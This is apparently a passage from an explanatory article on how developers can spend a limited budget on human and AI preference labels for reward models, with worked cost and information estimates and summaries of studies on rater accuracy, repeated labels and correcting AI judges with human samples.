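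Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where the model was least confident. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions, and they did not improve significantly where the model was wrong. Breaking questions into smaller parts helped with reading and factual research but not with detecting deception, perhaps because the separate parts no longer showed what the AI was trying to do.

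Developers can check whether raters accept suggestions too easily by planting false ones. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) added false error marks to translations and presented them as an earlier reviewer's. Raters removed most of these marks, but a minority of raters often left them in place. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who corrected an AI model's readings of data tables were more accurate if they viewed AI less favourably, because they accepted fewer of its errors. A rater who does well alone may do badly with an assistant, so developers who plan to give raters an assistant should screen them while they use it.

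## How should a feedback budget be spent?

Suppose a developer has $10,000 to spend on comparisons of short chatbot replies. Lay raters cost $50 an hour and experts $150, including the platform's charges. Each comparison takes 57 seconds, the average He and colleagues measured, so a lay comparison costs $0.79 and an expert one $2.38. The formula for bits per comparison then gives the amount of information that $10,000 buys.

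| Raters | Accuracy | Comparisons | Bits per comparison | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay | 65% | 12,600 | 0.07 | 830 |
| Lay | 75% | 12,600 | 0.19 | 2,400 |
| Lay | 80% | 12,600 | 0.28 | 3,500 |
| Expert | 90% | 4,200 | 0.53 | 2,200 |
| Expert | 95% | 4,200 | 0.71 | 3,000 |

Paying experts three times as much as lay raters nearly breaks even if the experts are right 90% of the time and the lay raters 75%. Small changes in accuracy matter more than small changes in pay. At that pay, experts are a much better buy if lay raters are right only 65% of the time, but a clearly worse one if lay raters reach 80%. An expert who takes two minutes per judgment instead of one provides half as much feedback for the same money.

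The timing figure is slightly optimistic because He and colleagues left out pauses of more than 30 seconds. A paid hour will therefore produce fewer comparisons than the table assumes.

### What a shared bias does to the sum

The table assumes errors are equally likely on every pair. Suppose instead that a fifth of the pairs include a polished answer with a mistake that only an expert would notice. Lay raters choose correctly in 85% of the ordinary pairs but only 35% of these, so their overall accuracy is still 75%. The budget buys about 2,500 lay comparisons of these pairs, and about 1,600 of them favour the wrong answer. The reward model learns to score the wrong answer 0.62 higher than the right one, and spending $100,000 would teach it the same preference with more certainty.

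If the developer can recognise such pairs in advance, perhaps because they concern medicine, experts need to judge only those. The same $10,000 then pays for about 7,200 lay comparisons and 1,800 expert ones, and both groups of raters are mostly right.

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in theory. In its model, a developer can buy the true answer to an item, or pay less for a judgement of which of two AI guesses is closer to that answer. If true answers make up a negligible share of the data, the final estimate doesn't converge on the truth, however many cheap judgements the developer buys. The cheap judgements are worth adding only if they provide enough information to justify their price. In the paper's test on the politeness of online requests, the researchers calculated these judgements from people's scores, so they contained no rater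 error of their own.

### New pairs or repeated labels?

Developers often collect several labels for each pair and train on the majority verdict, which *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes as standard practice. If raters are right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 84% of the time and conveys 0.37 bits. Spreading the three labels over three different pairs conveys more, 0.57 bits in total. Using the vote counts instead of just the verdict raises the 0.37 bits to 0.45, because a 3–0 vote is right 96% of the time and a 2–1 vote only 75%.

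This comparison leaves out the cost of producing new pairs. Taking a majority of three labels becomes the better buy once producing a new pair costs slightly more than a label. Generating two more chatbot replies costs much less than $0.79, but a prompt written by a lawyer costs much more.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved that for training classifiers, labelling many items once is better than labelling fewer items repeatedly if the raters' quality is above a threshold. Their experiments on images, some with simulated raters and some with real crowdsourced labels, supported this.

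Their method also estimates each rater's accuracy without repeated labels. It trains a model on the single labels, counts how often each rater disagrees with the model's predictions, gives less weight to those who disagree often, and trains again. Someone who answers at random will disagree with the model more than a careful rater, provided each has labelled enough items. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it underestimates the accuracy of the few raters who are right when most share a bias.

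Repeated labels are still worth buying for test sets, where a wrong label counts against a model that chose the right answer. With single labels from raters who are right 75% of the time, even a perfect reward model would score only 75%. Taking the majority of five labels raises that score to 90%, and the developer can reuse the test set for every later model. Raters also need to label a modest number of the same items so that the developer can measure how often they agree.

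Contested items need repeat labels as well, because a single label can't show that people disagree. Wang and colleagues required at least three independent raters for every pair in HelpSteer3. It is cheaper to ask two raters and add a third only when they disagree. With raters who are right 75% of the time, this gives the same majority verdicts as three labels per pair but needs an average of 2.4.

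### Which pairs to label

A developer can usually generate more pairs than raters can judge. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends choosing pairs with a small predicted difference in reward and spending more of the budget in early rounds of training. Its experiments used simulated raters and treated every pair as equally expensive to judge, although close pairs probably take people longer.

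The advantage of choosing pairs carefully may disappear with real raters. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested ways of choosing pairs on simulated control tasks. The paper's own method matched or beat the alternatives on most tasks when the labels were artificial and error-free, but no method beat choosing pairs at random when the labels were crowdsourced from humans. None of the resulting models predicted the human labels well, perhaps because the raters had different preferences.

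A reward model's prediction for a pair of answers may be uncertain because its training data contained nothing similar, or because the two answers are almost equally good. People can often judge the first kind of pair easily. On a near tie, they may pick the better answer only 60% of the time, and one comparison then gives 0.03 bits of information about which is better. A developer should therefore look for pairs that people can judge easily but the model can't, and check on a small batch that these pairs improve the model more than random ones.

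### More answers or more prompts?

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used simulations to test whether a test set should have more prompts or more answers per prompt. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and treated each in turn as the truth. They then measured how well the other models' test scores predicted the results of optimising against them. For the same number of comparisons, more answers per prompt improved predictions for best-of-N sampling, although on a small budget the benefit faded quickly as answers were added. For reinforcement learning, the extra answers helped little.

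*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) analyses theoretically how many answers a model should generate per prompt during reinforcement learning. If every answer takes the same compute, the paper's error bound strongly favours covering more prompts over generating more answers to each. If processing a prompt takes a lot of compute, the best number of answers per prompt grows with the ratio of compute per prompt to compute per answer, raised to the power 2/3, so it quadruples when the ratio rises eightfold.

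Raters' reading time works in a similar way to these computing costs. Suppose a prompt includes a 2,000-word document and each answer is 200 words long. At 240 words a minute, a rater needs 10 minutes to read the document and two answers, and less than 12 minutes to read it and four. By the earlier estimate, a ranking of four equally good answers is worth 3.8 comparisons, so the rater provides much more information per minute, even after allowing some time for the ranking itself. With a one-line prompt, the saving is smaller, and the money may be better spent on a new topic.

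### Buying labels while they are fresh

A reward model works best on text like its training data, so raters should mostly judge answers from the model the developer is about to train, or from a closely related one. The labels become less useful as that model changes.

A buyer who can't train on each batch of data as it arrives won't find the faults in time to correct them. Lambert describes a small contract, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. The buyer and supplier spend the first weeks refining the instructions, and the buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches because of poor quality. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Lambert thinks developers probably "waste" millions of dollars on data that never reaches a final model.

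The poor quality of early batches complicates the advice to spend more in early rounds. A small calibration batch before the first large order would help, because the developer could then spend heavily while the model still has the most to learn.

The same budget can also buy human-written example answers. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites estimates of $0.50 to $1 for a written answer and $0.67 for a human comparison. It concludes that, under most prices, a developer should buy some written answers first and then put more of the budget into preference data.

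### What AI feedback costs

The same paper reports that a comparison by GPT-4o on school mathematics cost $0.0011 in February 2025, about one six-hundredth of the human price. At these rates, $10,000 buys roughly 15,000 human comparisons or 9 million AI ones.

Nine million labels from one AI model still contain that model's biases, but a developer can bring the model's judgments closer to human standards at little cost. For example, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives AI judges almost the same guidelines as human raters, along with up to eight labelled examples from a trusted set. Any bias in those examples can affect every AI label.

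### Sending only some pairs to people

AI labels are cheap and often right, so a developer can reserve human raters for the pairs where they help most. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda, Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mix of human and AI labels, and used it to choose which pairs to send to people. Reward models trained on the resulting mixes did better than those trained on only human or only AI labels.

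Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for labels that the AI model probably got wrong:

1. An AI model labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels.
2. The developer sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model supports the AI label.
3. The developer reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and people judge the next most doubtful pairs.
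4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each counted several times, and on the AI labels that look reliable. The cycle then repeats.

On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, this raised agreement with the dataset's original human labels from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, with new human labels on only 6% of pairs. On a dataset of summaries, it raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0% with new human labels on 7%.

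Randomly chosen human labels helped much less. If an AI model mislabels a quarter of pairs, checking a random 6% corrects only 1.5% of the dataset. Even if every checked label were wrong, checking 6% would directly correct only 6% of the dataset, so much of the 15-point gain must come from reward models applying the corrections to similar pairs.

At these rates, $10,000 would cover a dataset of about 206,000 pairs. About 12,300 comparisons by lay raters would use nearly all the money, and the AI labels would cost about $230. The true cost would be higher because doubtful pairs take longer to judge. Xu and colleagues recommend splitting the human labels into about two batches. Collecting labels in batches improved accuracy by up to 4.2% over collecting them all at once, but smaller batches brought no clear further benefit.

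Language models trained with DPO on the final labels beat their starting model 58.1% of the time on HH-RLHF, compared with 55.7% for models trained on all the human labels. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to removing noisy and biased examples. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, and an AI judge may prefer a model trained largely on AI labels.

This method is poor at finding consistent AI biases. If the AI model always prefers longer answers, the reward model learns the same rule and strongly supports the resulting labels, so those pairs look reliable and people rarely check them. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample of the pairs that look most reliable, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. The method also copies any bias in the human labels, such as the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF.

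### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

A random sample of human labels can be used to estimate the average error in AI labels. Suppose an AI judge approves 60% of 10,000 answers. People check a random 500 of them and approve 52%, while the AI judge approved 62% of the same 500. The AI judge's approval rate is ten points too high on the sample, so subtracting ten points from 60% gives a corrected estimate of 50% for the full set.

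The AI judge's probabilities are more useful for this than its verdicts. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had three language models classify news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, then used the results to estimate differences between groups, such as how often comments on different platforms contained hate speech. Using the probabilities in a simple correction like the one above reduced the error by 3.4% to 20.8%. Without human correction, the probabilities gave better estimates in only five of nine cases.

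Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply a similar correction at each step of training. They combine three average adjustments to the model:

a × (from human labels on checked pairs) + b × (from AI labels on unchecked pairs) + (1 − a − b) × (from AI labels on checked pairs)

When a and b are both 1, this is the same sum as in the approval example, 52 + 60 − 62 = 50. The bias remaining in the adjustment is (1 − a) times the bias of the AI labels, so if a is 0.7, 30% of their bias remains. Setting a to 1 removes the bias, but then the random error can't fall below a level set by the number of human labels. ABC-Align estimates the best values of a and b during training. If the AI labels look accurate, it lowers a, which leaves some bias but reduces the random error.

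Frankel and colleagues tested this on about 80,000 comparisons. They kept human labels on 5% of the training pairs and used small reward models of varying quality to label the rest.

| AI labels' agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Correction with a = 1 | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
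| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

The clearest lesson is that pooling uncorrected AI labels with human ones helped when the AI labels agreed with people at least 74% of the time, but did harm at 66%. ABC-Align had the highest accuracy throughout, but it puzzlingly gained five points from AI labels that agreed with people no more often than chance. Those labels carried almost no information, so part of the gain probably came from something else, perhaps less overfitting to the few human labels.

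When the researchers instead flipped 20% of labels at random to simulate an AI judge, ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy with human labels on 1% of pairs, compared with 64% for those human labels alone. Random flips are a mild test because they add no systematic bias.

None of these corrections removes a bias that the human raters share, because they all treat the raters' labels as the truth. If lay raters are known to miss certain mistakes, a small expert sample is therefore a better basis for correction than a larger lay sample. The developer also has to choose the sample at random or know each pair's chance of selection. If people judge only the pairs that an algorithm flags as doubtful, the AI judge will look worse than it is. A developer who sends difficult pairs to people should therefore also pay them to judge some random ones.

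### Start with a pilot

Most of these choices depend on numbers that differ between tasks, and a pilot can measure them before the developer commits the budget. Suppose the developer takes 200 pairs of answers. For 100 of them, the better answer is known because an expert has checked the pair or planted a mistake. The developer randomly assigns lay raters to two groups, to keep the groups similar. One group compares the answers in each pair, and the other gives each answer a yes/no judgement. Two raters in each group judge every pair, so the developer can measure agreement. If a comparison takes 57 seconds and a yes/no judgement 35, the pilot costs about $700.

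The developer can then calculate bits per hour for each format. Suppose raters comparing answers choose the better one in 75% of the known pairs, which gives 11.9 bits an hour. Suppose also that their yes/no verdicts on the two answers differ in half the pairs and favour the better answer in 88% of those, which gives 12.1 bits an hour. Neither format then has a real advantage in ranking answers, but yes/no judgements are the better choice if the developer also needs to know which answers are acceptable.

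A pilot of this size can rule out a bad format, but it can't show which of two closely matched formats is better. With 200 comparisons of known pairs, a measured accuracy of 75% is consistent with a true accuracy from about 69% to 81%. Over that range, the information in each comparison varies almost threefold, from 0.11 to 0.30 bits.

A developer can check whether two raters' errors are independent by measuring how often they agree. If each is right on 75% of the known pairs and their errors are independent, they should agree on about 62% of those pairs. If they agree on 75%, many of their mistakes fall on the same pairs, and the developer should look at what those pairs have in common.

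If agreement is close to 62% and the mistakes follow no pattern, the developer can spend the remaining $9,300 on about 11,700 single comparisons. If most of the mistakes favour the longer answer, they should rewrite the instructions and have new raters compare the known pairs again, which costs about $160. Experts can then judge the kinds of pairs that lay raters still get wrong.
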